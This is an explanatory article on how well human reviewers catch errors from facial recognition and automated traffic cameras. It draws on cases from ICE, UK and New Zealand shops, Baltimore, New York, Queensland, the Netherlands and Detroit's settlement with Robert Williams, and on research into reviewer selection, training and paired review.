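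US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gives its officers an app called Mobile Fortify, which photographs a face and searches government databases for a name and immigration status. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the news site 404 Media that ICE officials had told him the agency treats an apparent match as a definitive finding about a person's status. He said they also told him that an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate.

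This is a politician's account of what officials told him, and the agency may have changed its practice since. If he is right, the policy reverses the usual purpose of review. A London officer can use a document to show that an alert is false, whereas an ICE officer could use the match to dismiss the document. A human makes the decision in both cases, so both would satisfy a rule that only required human involvement.

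Some documents are forged, which is presumably why an immigration agency would want a biometric check. That is a good reason to investigate when the document and the match disagree, but not to assume that the match is right. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that two scans of one woman had returned two different names, at least one of which must have been wrong.

### Two supermarket staff for every alert

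Shops have fewer ways than the police to correct a false match. Staff can compare the images, but they cannot require customers to identify themselves, and they usually have no investigator to pass the case to. They decide whether to approach the person and perhaps ask them to leave.

The New Zealand Privacy Commissioner's 2025 inquiry examined Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial in 25 supermarkets. The system was unusually careful, in that two trained staff had to confirm each match and the watchlists listed people who had behaved in seriously harmful ways. The commissioner found that the trial complied with the country's privacy law, largely because of safeguards like these.

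The system raised 1,742 alerts and staff confirmed 1,208 of them, or 69%. They did not confirm the other 534, which suggests that they did not simply approve whatever the software reported. They may have correctly rejected hundreds of false matches or wrongly rejected some true ones, and some customers may have left before a second person could look.

The double check did not stop every mistake. In Rotorua, staff wrongly took a customer named Te Ani Solomon for somebody on the watchlist and told her to leave, although she offered identification. Foodstuffs blamed human error. Her offer should have prompted a further check, because it gave staff evidence besides her face. The two-person rule covered how staff judged the alert, but it did little to protect her if they would not reconsider after agreeing on a match.

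In early 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in south London told Warren Rajah to leave after the store's facial recognition system raised an alert. Sainsbury's said the technology had worked and its staff had approached the wrong person. Facewatch, which supplies the system, said Rajah was not in its database. Rajah had to send Facewatch a photograph of himself and a copy of his passport to establish this.

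If the companies are right, a human introduced the error in Rajah's case, and even a perfect comparison of the two images on the screen would not have prevented it. Staff also have to find the person from the alert among the customers in the shop. This is another comparison of unfamiliar faces, and they may have to make it from memory while the person moves around. The rules on confirming matches do not usually mention this step.

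Someone can also be on the watchlist by mistake. Danielle Horan had to leave two Home Bargains shops in Manchester in 2025 because staff had wrongly accused her of stealing toilet roll and her picture was on a Facewatch watchlist. The software recognised her correctly, so a second or third reviewer would also have confirmed the match. To protect her, somebody would have had to check the accusation before adding her photograph.

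### The matches that reviewers turn down

Publicity about wrongful arrests and ejections gives a misleading impression of reviewers because it leaves out their successes. When an operator correctly rejects a false match, nothing happens to the person in the photograph, so they never learn that the software picked them out, and the case doesn't make the news.

The number of wrongful arrests alone cannot show how well reviewers catch false matches. Suppose a force learns of five wrongful arrests in a year. If the software produced ten false matches, reviewers caught half of them. If it produced 500, they caught 99%.

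| | The match is true | The match is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer confirms it** | Further evidence or a conviction may support it | May come to light through an alibi, a complaint or a trial |
| **Reviewer rejects it** | The offender stays unidentified and the mistake usually goes unnoticed | The reviewer was right, but this is invisible unless somebody records it |

A log of rejections would help, but it would not be enough, because a reviewer who rejected every match, including the correct ones, would also log many rejections. To measure how well reviewers distinguish true matches from false ones, a force would also have to find out who was in the image, at least for a sample of matches.

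Police Scotland's search totals reveal little about how well human review works. The force made 4,006 searches in 2023–24 and obtained 81 positive matches, or 2%, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. Of these, 57 came from the Police National Database and 24 from a database of child abuse images. In the searches that produced no lead, operators may have correctly rejected a list of strangers or overlooked the right person, or the software may have found nobody worth reporting.

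In some searches, the offender's photograph may not have been searchable. Computer Weekly reports that a software fault had caused Police Scotland to save custody images too small, so a sizeable portion of them could not be used in face searches. An operator who does not know this might expect a known local offender to appear on the list and settle for the nearest lookalike.

Figures on successful identifications have a similar gap, because they count the names that each method supplied but not how many were correct. Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, obtained data on 17,760 images of unidentified suspects that the force received in the year to March 2025. Staff or software put names to 10,431 of them, and facial recognition accounted for 2,126 (20%) of those, according to the New Statesman. Neville argues that the force should spend more on people who are good at recognising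 faces. That may be sensible, but the figures do not show whether staff were more accurate than the software.

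## Whether human checks stop wrong fines

Traffic cameras are a better test of human review than face searches, because reviewers check very large numbers of camera results and some authorities publish how many are rejected. In Queensland, Australia, reviewers reject nearly everything the software flags. In Baltimore and New York, a person was also meant to check every case, but thousands of wrong fines still went out, including one for a car that was stationary in the photographs.

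### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

Queensland's roadside cameras photograph passing drivers, and software checks the photographs for drivers holding phones or not wearing seatbelts. An employee of the company that runs the cameras checks each case the software flags, using a photograph the system has cropped to hide irrelevant details. Two people at the state's revenue office then review the cases the company passes on and decide whether to issue a fine. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the totals for 2024.

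| Stage | Cases | Share passed to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Software assesses the photographs | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| The company's reviewers check what the software flagged | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Revenue office staff check what the company passed on | 137,000 | 83% |
| The revenue office issues a fine | 114,000 | |

The software can assess one photograph twice, once for a phone and once for a seatbelt, so there were fewer than 208.4 million photographs.

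Only about one flagged case in 24 led to a fine. If the software had issued fines by itself at the same setting, the 23 that human reviewers rejected would have led to fines too. This is good evidence that people can filter out a camera's mistakes. It does not show how many wrong fines a fully automated system would produce, because the state can reasonably flag so many cases only if people check them. An authority without reviewers would presumably set a much higher threshold and miss more offences.

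The revenue office rejected about 23,000 of the cases that the company's reviewers had passed, or one in six, so its staff were clearly not approving everything. Some of the rejected cases may have been real offences that the office could not pursue, for example because nobody could read the plate.

These totals do not show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong. They include fines that the office later withdrew, but those are not counted separately. The state's transport department runs weekly audits to test whether the software's results agree with human assessments. These audits can show that the software is getting worse, but they miss errors that the software and the reviewer both make, such as when a dark wallet fools them both. In a similar programme in Victoria, another Australian state, the auditor-general found poor record-keeping and inaccurate data, according to Smy in *Victoria's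 AI road cameras under fire in damning audit*.

### Twenty-four seconds a ticket

By contrast, the people reviewing Baltimore's speed camera cases expected nearly every case to be right. In 2012 the city fined Daniel Doty $40 for driving at 38 mph in a 25 mph zone. The photographs on the ticket showed his car waiting at a red light with its brake lights on. A three-second video showed that the car did not move, according to Raw Story's *Baltimore man gets speed camera ticket for going 0 mph* (2012).

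Two human checks should have caught the speeding ticket issued to a car that was sitting at a red light. The contractor, Xerox, said it checked each ticket before a police officer reviewed it, and the officer had to swear that the vehicle was going at least 12 mph over the limit. The police department said that one officer could review up to 1,200 citations in a day, according to KAZU's *Speed Camera Nabs Car Sitting At Red Light* (2012). That allows 24 seconds per citation in an eight-hour shift without a break.

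That is enough time to watch a three-second video and see that a car is stationary. The pace was a maximum, so the officer who approved Doty's ticket may have had longer. The city issued roughly 700,000 speed camera tickets in the 2012 financial year, or about 2,800 per working day. Two or three officers working at full pace could have reviewed that many.

Lack of time therefore does not fully explain the mistake. Luke Broadwater, one of the Baltimore Sun reporters who exposed the errors, told IRE, an association of investigative journalists, that the police reviewers "probably just assumed" the readings were accurate. This was a guess, but it fits the experiments in which people missed more mismatched faces when mismatches were rare. City officials claimed throughout 2012 that fewer than 0.25% of tickets were wrong. An officer who believed this would have expected fewer than three wrong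 tickets in a day's 1,200, but at the error rate a later audit found, there would have been about 120.

Most of those would have been much harder to spot than Doty's, because a photograph of a moving car looks the same whether the car was going 38 mph or 25. The reporters found errors by measuring distances at the sites. If a camera takes two photographs half a second apart and records 38 mph, the car should have moved about 28 feet between them. If road markings show that it moved only 18 feet, it was going about 25 mph. An officer could do the same calculation, but would need to know the distances at each site and would take more than 24 seconds.

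After the Baltimore Sun's reports, Xerox admitted that five cameras had an error rate of 5.2%. Those cameras had generated at least 15,000 tickets, according to *Some Baltimore Speed Cameras Shuttered After Errors*, a Sun report of December 2012. If the rate applied to all 15,000, about 780 were wrong.

The city then hired a consulting firm, URS, to audit nearly 1,000 tickets from 37 of the 83 cameras, all from one random day in 2012. The city kept the results secret until the Sun obtained them (Broadwater and Calvert, 2014, *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates*). URS could confirm about 64% of the tickets, but found that more than 10% were wrong and another 26% were questionable. Twelve cameras made no errors, but one was wrong in 58% of cases.

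The Sun calculated that a 10% error rate over the whole year would mean 70,000 wrong tickets and $2.8 million in fines. This assumes that one day and 37 cameras were typical, so the true number could be quite different. The Baltimore Mayor's Office's *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014) called the audit "inconclusive" and said the city had already cancelled and refunded erroneous citations. According to Baltimore Fishbowl, the mayor also doubted that URS was qualified to do a complete review and trusted Xerox's own audit more. But even if the true error rate was half what URS found, it was still 20 times what officials had claimed.

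A new contractor, Brekford, took over in January 2013 and did no better. The city switched the cameras off in April and ended the contract in December. *Baltimore, Maryland Looks To Revive Traffic Cameras*, an article on a website that campaigns against traffic cameras, summarises the city council's later investigation. The council found that Brekford had issued tickets without time stamps, which would have made it impossible to check a speed from the photographs. It also found that the city and its contractor had too few staff for the volume of tickets, and that the city had come to depend on the income. Burns (2015), reporting on the same investigation for the radio station WYPR, adds that the contractor earned more when the cameras produced more tickets. The contractor also did the first check, so it had a reason not to reject many tickets.

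### Legal parking in New York

New York wrongly issued about 3,800 bus-lane tickets because of two mistakes, only one of which a careful reviewer could have caught from the video. Cameras behind the windscreens of city buses film the road ahead, and software from the company Hayden AI determines whether a vehicle has stopped illegally. An employee of the city's transport department is then supposed to watch each video before deciding whether to issue a ticket.

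On the M79 route, legal parking spaces interrupt the bus lane. The software's map did not include them, so more than 870 legally parked vehicles got tickets in 2024. NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations* quotes one of the drivers, Johnatan Cuji, who said the photograph on his ticket showed his car outside the bus lane. If he is right, the reviewer could have seen the mistake by looking at the road markings.

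The other tickets, about 3,000 of the 3,800, went to drivers on the M79 and Bx35 routes during a 60-day period in which the authority had meant to send only warnings. The videos could have shown real violations, but a reviewer could not have known from them that fines had not yet started on that route. Checking the videos therefore could not have stopped these tickets, which made up more than three-quarters of the wrong ones. The authority says it normally uses the warning period to find faults such as the missing parking spaces. By issuing fines during that period, it lost the chance to correct the map first.

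The transport department would not explain how its reviewers missed the legally parked cars. Its red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras together issue more than 40,000 violations a day. At Baltimore's maximum pace, checking them would take 33 people working full shifts every day of the week. New York is large enough to employ that many reviewers, but the department would not say how many it has.

George Han, a dermatologist who lives near the M79 route, received about a dozen of the tickets, including three in one day. *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (Rose, 2025) reports that Han first tried to fight them in court, without much success, and got apologies only after he went to a local television station. According to New York City, the bus-lane fine rises from $50 for a first offence to $250 for a fifth within 12 months, so five wrong tickets in that period would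 cost a driver $750.

Rutgers CUPR's *Human review, responsibility should be the 'core feature' of AI solutions* reports a similar case in Alameda, California, where a bus operator wrongly issued $110 tickets to cars in legal spaces away from a bus stop. As in New York, the operator said that staff had reviewed the cases.

### A hand held to the head

A reviewer can easily misread some photographs even when they contain the evidence needed. In October 2023, a Dutch police camera photographed Tim Hanssen on the A2 motorway near Weert with one hand beside his head. He received a fine of €380, plus €9 in administrative costs, for using a phone. He says he was scratching his head, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 860*.

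According to the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the system, called MONOcam, finds and reads a number plate, then locates the windscreen above it and searches the driver's side for hands, devices and phone holders. If it detects a hand holding a device, it saves the photographs, and an employee decides whether they show an offence.

According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Hanssen seems at first glance to be on the phone, but a closer look shows nothing in his hand. The employee approved the fine. Another reviewer would probably approve it too if the test were whether the driver looks as if he is making a call, but not if the phone had to be visible.

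PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025) describes another Dutch driver, Floortje, who was holding an ice pack against her face as she drove home from having a wisdom tooth removed. Her boyfriend received the €439 fine because the car was his. The reviewer is harder to blame in this case, since an ice pack and a phone could look much alike through a windscreen.

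These two complaints are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen. Dutch News' *Many more are caught using phone in traffic thanks to camera* (2026) reports that a newer set of phone-detecting cameras led to about 73,000 fines in 2025. If 1% of those were wrong, the press would probably hear about only a few of the 730 cases. MONOcam's operators delete rejected photographs at once, which protects the privacy of drivers who did nothing wrong but also prevents anyone from checking later whether the reviewers rejected the right ones.

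### Errors that are not in the picture

Whether a reviewer can catch an error depends mainly on where the error arose.

| What went wrong | Could a reviewer tell from the image? |
|---|---|
| The camera recorded a speed for a stationary car | Yes |
| The camera recorded a plausible but wrong speed for a moving car | Only by measuring how far the car moved between timed photographs |
| The software took another object, or an empty hand, for a phone | Sometimes, if the image is sharp enough |
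| The software misread a number plate | Usually, by reading the plate or comparing the car with the register |
| The map left out a legal parking space | Only if the signs or markings are in view |
| The authority had not yet started issuing fines | No |
| A thief had taken the vehicle | No |

Misread plates still cause wrong fines, even though they should be the easiest of these errors to catch. Data School's *Algoritmes in actie* (2025) describes a woman in the east of the Netherlands who kept getting parking fines from a city she had never visited. A car that scans parked vehicles had been misreading the dented plate on someone else's car as hers. A reviewer who compared the parked car with the vehicle on the register might have noticed, unless the two were the same model and colour.

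More careful reviewers would not prevent the errors at the bottom of the table. In 2023 a Dutch court annulled a fine because of a theft before the offence (Rechtspraak.nl, *ECLI:NL:RBNHO:2023:14077*, 2023). Even the prosecution agreed that the owner should not have to pay. A reviewer could have learned of the theft only from another record, such as a police report.

Some faults are visible only across many cases. An officer in Baltimore who approved tickets one at a time could not easily see that one camera was wrong more often than it was right. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Red Light Camera Program Management* (2014) describes a similar problem in Chicago, where a newspaper discovered sudden spikes in red-light violations at some junctions. City transport officials had not known about the spikes until the reporters told them, and could not explain them.

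Queensland's auditor-general, Rachel Vagg, told a parliamentary committee that people should check what goes into a system as well as what comes out of it (Queensland Parliament, *Public Briefing*, 2025). In New York, checking the inputs would have meant comparing the map and the start date with the city's own records. One person could have done that once for each route, whereas 3,800 checks of the videos did not reveal the problem.

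### Agreement is easy to mistake for accuracy

Montgomery County, Maryland, said that its cameras had "a high accuracy rate" because 94% of speed camera events and 87% of red-light events in the 2019 financial year led to citations. These are the shares of events that reviewers approved, and they would include any wrong readings that the reviewers missed, as reviewers in Baltimore did.

Error counts can overstate the number of wrong fines. The Maryland General Assembly defines an "erroneous violation" as a case that a contractor submits for review and that is apparently inaccurate for a technical reason within the contractor's control. Its examples include a plate that does not match the vehicle and an image of a stopped car. A case can therefore count as an error even if the reviewer rejects it and nobody pays a fine.

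This matters for a later Baltimore audit, conducted after the city restarted its cameras with three layers of review. *Baltimore, Maryland Speed Cams Generate 24,237 Bogus Tickets*, from the same anti-camera website, says the city comptroller found an error rate of at least 2.9% over ten months. If the comptroller used the legal definition, reviewers may have caught many of the 24,237 errors before a ticket went out, so the figure would partly reflect successful review.

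The New York City Comptroller (2024) audited the city's speed cameras and found errors in almost 12% of the events in its sample. These errors included speeding cars that the contractor had wrongly let off, so the share of drivers who were wrongly fined must have been lower.

### Why appeals miss most errors

Both supporters of automated fines and authorities that use human reviewers rely on appeals to correct wrong fines. The people in these cases were unusually well equipped to object. Doty was a lawyer, Han was a doctor willing to go on television, and Hanssen builds image-analysis software. Journalists may prefer to report on such people, so they are not a fair sample of those who contest fines, but their cases suggest how much effort contesting a fine can take.

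A driver first has to realise that the fine is wrong. Doty could see that his car had been standing still, and Han knew he had parked legally. But a driver accused of doing 38 mph on an ordinary day probably can't remember how fast they were going and may assume that the camera was right. Plausible speeds from a faulty sensor are the hardest errors for reviewers to see, and they are also among the hardest for drivers to recognise.

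Contesting a wrong fine can cost a driver more than paying it, even if the driver wins. Baltimore dropped Doty's ticket before he could present his case, and the judge refused to award him costs, according to the ABA Journal's *City Dismisses $40 Speeding Ticket re Litigator's Motionless Car*. Doty said in WTOP's *Baltimore speed cam cites a stopped car* (2012) that the court had declined to view the video. The dismissal was the right result for him, but it meant that nobody at the hearing examined why the camera had recorded 38 mph or how many other drivers it had affected.

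Drivers may also lack proof. In a 2024 case about a roadside stop, a Dutch judge held that a bare denial was not enough to cast doubt on a trained officer's statement that he had seen a phone (Rechtspraak.nl's *ECLI:NL:RBZWB:2024:7869* (2024)). In a camera case, the judge can look at the photograph, but if it is unclear, the driver may again have little to offer except a denial. Nott mentions a Florida man who received a camera-based citation for illegally passing a school bus on a scooter he did not own. The plate in the image was unclear, and the authorities cancelled the citation only after news coverage.

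According to the City of Baltimore's *Automated Traffic Violation Enforcement System (ATVES)* page, failing to pay, request a review or contest a citation by the due date is an automatic admission of liability. A wrong ticket that someone ignored or paid to avoid trouble then looks the same in the city's records as a correct one.

The number of overturned fines can therefore be far smaller than the number of wrong ones. If 10% of Baltimore's 700,000 tickets were wrong, as the audit suggested, and drivers contested one in 20 of those 70,000 tickets and won half the time, the city would overturn 1,750 tickets, or 0.25% of the total. Officials also used 0.25% as their upper limit, though they may have arrived at it in some other way. In this example, an authority that judged its cameras by successful appeals could in good faith report an error rate 40 times too low.

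Counting overturned fines can also overstate the number of wrong ones, because some are overturned for reasons other than factual error. For example, in Rechtspraak.nl's *ECLI:NL:RBNNE:2024:5261* (2024), a Dutch judge set aside a fine because public records indicated that the officer's oath of office had expired, though the driver may well have committed the offence. Such cases could outnumber real errors where the cameras are very accurate, but the resulting overcount would be far smaller than the undercount from 70,000 wrong tickets that hardly anyone contested.

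URS avoided both problems by sampling tickets whether or not anyone had objected to them, but it could not determine if each ticket was right or wrong for about a quarter of the sample.

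## What makes a review catch more errors

Reviewers in Queensland rejected 23 of every 24 cases the software flagged, while reviewers in Baltimore approved a speeding ticket for a car stopped at a red light. An agency can change who reviews the cases, what they see and how many of them must agree. Most research on these choices is about faces, and it supports some choices much better than others.

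### Choosing people who are good at it

The evidence for selecting reviewers by ability is fairly strong. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023), seven super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces, got 76% of the lists right on a candidate-list test on which passport officers had scored 48%.

The researchers also entered a larger group of super-recognisers in a test for forensic scientists, with 20 difficult pairs of faces.

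| Group | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Students and police officers with no relevant experience | 106 | 76.2% |
| Face recognition programs | 10 | 87.6% |
| Super-recognisers | 37 | 88.0% |
| Forensic examiners | 16 | 91.0% |
| Forensic laboratories, answering as a team | 19 | 97.4% |

Accuracy here means the chance of rating a random pair showing the same person as more alike than a random pair showing different people, so guessing would score 50%. The programs, super-recognisers and examiners did not differ significantly in accuracy.

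But super-recognisers and examiners made different mistakes. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident "same person" answers, while the examiners made no such errors. Super-recognisers who worked for the police leaned towards "same person" even more than those from the general public. An agency that hires people for their overall score could therefore end up with reviewers who accept false matches too readily, so it should also check how well candidates reject them.

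Towler and colleagues suggest that super-recognisers could screen search results and pass likely matches to examiners. This would save time, since the examiners reported spending about 26 minutes on each pair and the super-recognisers about three.

Testing reviewers is a more reliable way to judge their accuracy than relying on their job titles. In UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers*, the psychologist David White describes a 2018 study in which individual scores ranged from no better than guessing to perfect in every group, including the professionals.

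### Short courses mostly add confidence

Training is a more common remedy than selection, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) tested people before and after four courses that government agencies used. Two one-hour online courses made no difference. Neither did a half-day course for 204 staff at an Australian agency, although 93% of them believed they had improved.

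A three-day course for British police staff raised their scores on clear studio photographs. But on images like those in real cases, the trainees scored 72% after the course, against 71% for untrained students. Examiners may be skilled because they trained for much longer with mentors, or they may have been good at matching faces before they took the job.

The HMICFRS inspectors' call for mandatory training still makes sense, because many investigators need to learn that a match is only a lead. A short course can probably teach this, but it could do some harm if trainees also come away believing they can now spot a false match.

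### What the reviewer sees first

Seeing the software's label makes people more likely to agree with it, so an agency could ask reviewers to record their own answer before they see the software's. Mueller and colleagues used this order, but they had no group that saw the software's result first, so their experiment does not show whether the order helps.

In a police search, it is also hard to hide the software's result from the reviewer, who knows that a face is on the screen only because the software picked it. Adding some faces that the software scored low would make the result less obvious. For a candidate list, the system could also shuffle the faces and hide the scores until the reviewer has answered. Hiding the scores permanently may be a mistake, because seeing them seemed to make participants in Mueller and colleagues' study less inclined to say "match".

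Reviewers don't need to know a candidate's criminal record to compare two faces, and knowing it could mislead them. The face experiments did not test whether hiding case details helps, but hiding them takes little effort. One employee could check that the search is lawful, and another could compare the images without seeing those details.

Reviewers also need enough time. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people rely more on the software when they have to hurry.

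### When two reviewers must agree

Suppose a system raises 100 alerts, of which four are false. Each reviewer accepts half of the false alerts and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. On average, one reviewer would accept two false alerts and 86.4 of the 96 true ones.

If two such reviewers must both confirm a match, the result depends on how often they make the same mistakes. The chance that both miss a false match is *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the share that each misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. *ρ* is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. Replacing *m* with 0.9 gives the chance that both confirm a true match.

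| Review | False matches left | True matches kept | True matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 96 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 86.4 | 9.6 |
| Two reviewers, *ρ* = 0 | 1 | 77.8 | 18.2 |
| Two reviewers, *ρ* = 0.6 | 1.6 | 82.9 | 13.1 |
| Two reviewers, *ρ* = 1 | 2 | 86.4 | 9.6 |

If the correlation is the same for both kinds of mistake, the second reviewer rejects about 8.6 true matches for each extra false match they stop, unless *ρ* is 1, in which case the second reviewer changes nothing. That may be acceptable if a confirmed match leads to an arrest, but it's harder to justify if officers would only ask the person for a name.

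An agency could instead tell a single reviewer to be stricter. Under the earlier model of sensitivity and response bias, a reviewer strict enough to let through only one false match would keep about 70 true ones, compared with 78 for two independent reviewers. So adding a second reviewer works better than making one stricter, provided the two are independent.

Two people's judgements of the same photographs are unlikely to be fully independent, because a lookalike who fools one may well fool the other. In the forensic test, super-recognisers' and examiners' ratings of pairs showing different people had an average correlation of 0.37. This is only a rough guide to *ρ*, because there were only seven such pairs and people can give similar ratings without making the same mistakes. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners agree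 with one another more than super-recognisers do, though some of that agreement may come from both examiners being right.

The agency can at least avoid adding to the correlation by not telling the second reviewer the first one's answer, though the EU's two-person rule does not clearly require this. A second reviewer who receives only confirmed matches can infer that answer, so the agency would also have to send the alerts that the first reviewer rejected. In the example, the second reviewer would check all 100 alerts instead of about 88, which is only about 12 more.

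### Averaging people and machines

Averaging two reviewers' ratings takes into account how sure each of them was, which requiring them to agree does not. One of the ratings can come from facial recognition software. For example, suppose 1 means "surely the same person" and 5 means "surely different". If a reviewer leans towards "same" with a 2 and the software's score converts to a 5, the average is 3.5, which is above the midpoint and so counts as "different". A reviewer's weak leaning therefore cannot overrule a correct, high-confidence score from the software, as it often did when people had the final say.

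In the 2018 study by Phillips, White and others, averaging the ratings of one forensic examiner and the best algorithm gave perfect accuracy, according to UNSW. Later work is less encouraging about averaging an algorithm's ratings with just anyone's. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two existing tests whose participants ranged from students to professional examiners.

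| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 184 |
| Pairs of faces | 84 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the software alone | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| Everyone averaged with the software | 96.2% | 94.4% |
| Only suitable people averaged with the software | 96.9% | 97.5% |

In the first test, averaging helped overall, but about a quarter of the people made the result worse than the software alone. In the second, averaging every person's answers with the software's lowered mean accuracy. Phillips and colleagues found that averaging works when the two partners are about equally accurate, which they call the proximal accuracy rule. A person could score up to 9 points below the software in the first test, or 19 points below it in the second, and still improve the result. The last row of the table shows the result of using the software's answer alone for anyone further behind.

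The gains in that last row may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same answers they used to measure the improvement. An agency would first have to test its reviewers to find out who was accurate enough. If the law requires a human decision, the agency could not replace the less accurate reviewers with software alone, so it would need to find better ones.

Averaging helps most when people and software make different mistakes. Towler and colleagues found that strangers the software rated as alike tended to look slightly less alike to people, although this finding again comes from seven pairs. Police may gain less than the experiments suggest, because every match that reaches a reviewer already has a high score, which makes the score less useful for separating true matches from false ones.

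### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An agency can measure how often its reviewers miss false matches by secretly adding some to their normal work. If a reviewer misses 50 out of 100 planted false matches, their true miss rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Real errors are usually too rare to use for this estimate. The Metropolitan Police had only ten known false alerts in a year, spread across all their officers.

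People miss more mismatches when these are rare, so planted errors might also help keep reviewers alert. In the example with four false alerts in 100, adding seven planted ones would raise the share of false alerts to about one in ten, but people in Papesh and Goldinger's experiment still missed nearly half of the mismatches at that rate. Raising the share to half would take 92 planted alerts, which would nearly double the work. Planted errors are therefore better for measuring how many false alerts reviewers miss than for reducing that number, unless a share between one in ten and half helps enough.

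The planted false matches should be convincing lookalikes, or the test will make reviewers seem better than they are. The agency should also plant true matches, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Somebody has to remove the planted cases before an officer acts on them. An authority could test reviewers of traffic camera images the same way, by adding old photographs labelled with a speed it knows to be wrong.

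### Why corroboration is different from another look

However an agency arranges these checks, some false matches will get through because every reviewer compares the same two faces. If a burglar's innocent twin is in the database, ten careful reviewers could all confirm the match. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as phone records, could clear the twin.

Good corroboration has the same advantage, because an innocent lookalike is no more likely than any other innocent person to have the stolen goods at home. Suppose the 100 alerts in the example were matches from retrospective searches, and the police looked for unrelated evidence against everyone whom one reviewer had confirmed. If they found it for 80% of the right people and 5% of the wrong ones, about 0.1 false matches and 69 true ones would remain. Removing nearly as many false matches through review alone would take five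 fully independent reviewers, who would keep only 57 true ones.

Corroboration can also show whether the person committed the offence. Even a correct match may only prove that the person was in a shop on the day of a theft.

### What Detroit agreed to change

The city of Detroit accepted strict rules on corroboration in June 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested for a shop theft after a false match. White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports that the city also agreed to pay him $300,000. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) sets out the terms:

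- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off a match before the investigator receives it.
- The police may not arrest anyone or request a warrant based only on a match, or on a match and a line-up. They need other reliable evidence and the approval of two commanding officers.
- They also need independent evidence before they can put a suspect in a photo line-up. Only someone who saw the offender in person may view it, and the officer showing the photographs must not know which one is the suspect.
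- If anyone is charged in a case that involved a face search, the prosecutor must receive the paperwork from the search.
- The force had to audit past cases, going back to 2017, in which an arrest or warrant followed a match.

A federal court can enforce the Detroit settlement agreement for four years. In its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), the ACLU, which represented Williams, calls a line-up based only on a face search "rigged".

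The paperwork must also state how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database. This is useful because a match deserves more doubt if the database has five photographs of a man and the search returned only one. However, the examiner also has to record the alleged crime and the person's suspected role before running the search, so the examiner already knows about the case when comparing the faces.

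The rules on line-ups probably matter more than the extra signatures. According to BridgeDetroit, a local news site, the Detroit police's 2019 policy required an analyst to verify each match and a supervisor to approve it, and barred arrests based on a match alone. In February 2023 the police still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking after another false match.

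The Detroit Police Department began to tighten its rules before the settlement. Its August 2023 policy, *Facial Recognition* (2023), required two commanding officers to approve an arrest that followed a match. By March 2024, a second analyst was also checking matches, according to *Facial Recognition* (2024), the department's presentation to its civilian oversight board. The settlement made such protections harder to remove.

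### Fewer searches, but not necessarily better ones

Detroit's police ran 100 facial recognition searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) instead lists 102 searches with 40 possible matches in 2023, and 27 searches with 15 possible matches in 2024. The department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records one lead from the nine searches in 2025.

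The force attributes the fall to the stricter rules. The fall means fewer innocent people are at risk of a false match, but it does not show that reviewers have become better at catching errors. If one search in 100 still led to a wrongful arrest, roughly the known rate in 2023, there would be a 91% chance of no wrongful arrests in nine searches. A year without one would therefore be weak evidence that reviewers had improved.

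The fall in leads is as hard to interpret as Police Scotland's search totals, because examiners may have rejected more false matches or overlooked the right people. Detroit police told BridgeDetroit that they have no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. They had completed the audit of past cases but could not immediately provide a summary.

### Records that would show whether review works

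Detroit publishes more than many forces. Its weekly reports cover the crimes it investigated, the race and gender of the people in the images it searched, and any breaches of policy, but not whether the leads were correct. In Scotland, a person verifies every search result, but the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) found that Police Scotland collected no specific data to assess whether the technology was effective.

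To prove that its review works, an agency would need to link each search or alert to what happened afterwards.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The image searched, the candidates and their scores, the threshold and the software version | What the reviewer had to work with, and whether a fault affects many cases |
| Each reviewer's answer before and after seeing the score, and the time taken | Whether reviewers follow the software and whether they have enough time |
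| The second reviewer's separate answer | How often the two disagree |
| Rejected matches as well as confirmed ones | How much reviewers filter out |
| Results on planted true and false matches, by demographic group and image quality | How often reviewers make each kind of mistake, and for whom |
| The corroboration, where it came from and when the police found it | Whether they had independent evidence before the arrest |
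| Any stop, arrest, charge or later clearance | What harm the remaining errors caused |
| The true identity of the person in the image, for a random sample of confirmed and rejected matches | Whether reviewers were right in real cases |

The true identity of the person in an image will often be the hardest fact to establish. A conviction does not always prove that a match was correct, and the police cannot always find out who was in the image after a reviewer has rejected every candidate. Planted matches avoid this problem because the agency already knows the person's identity.

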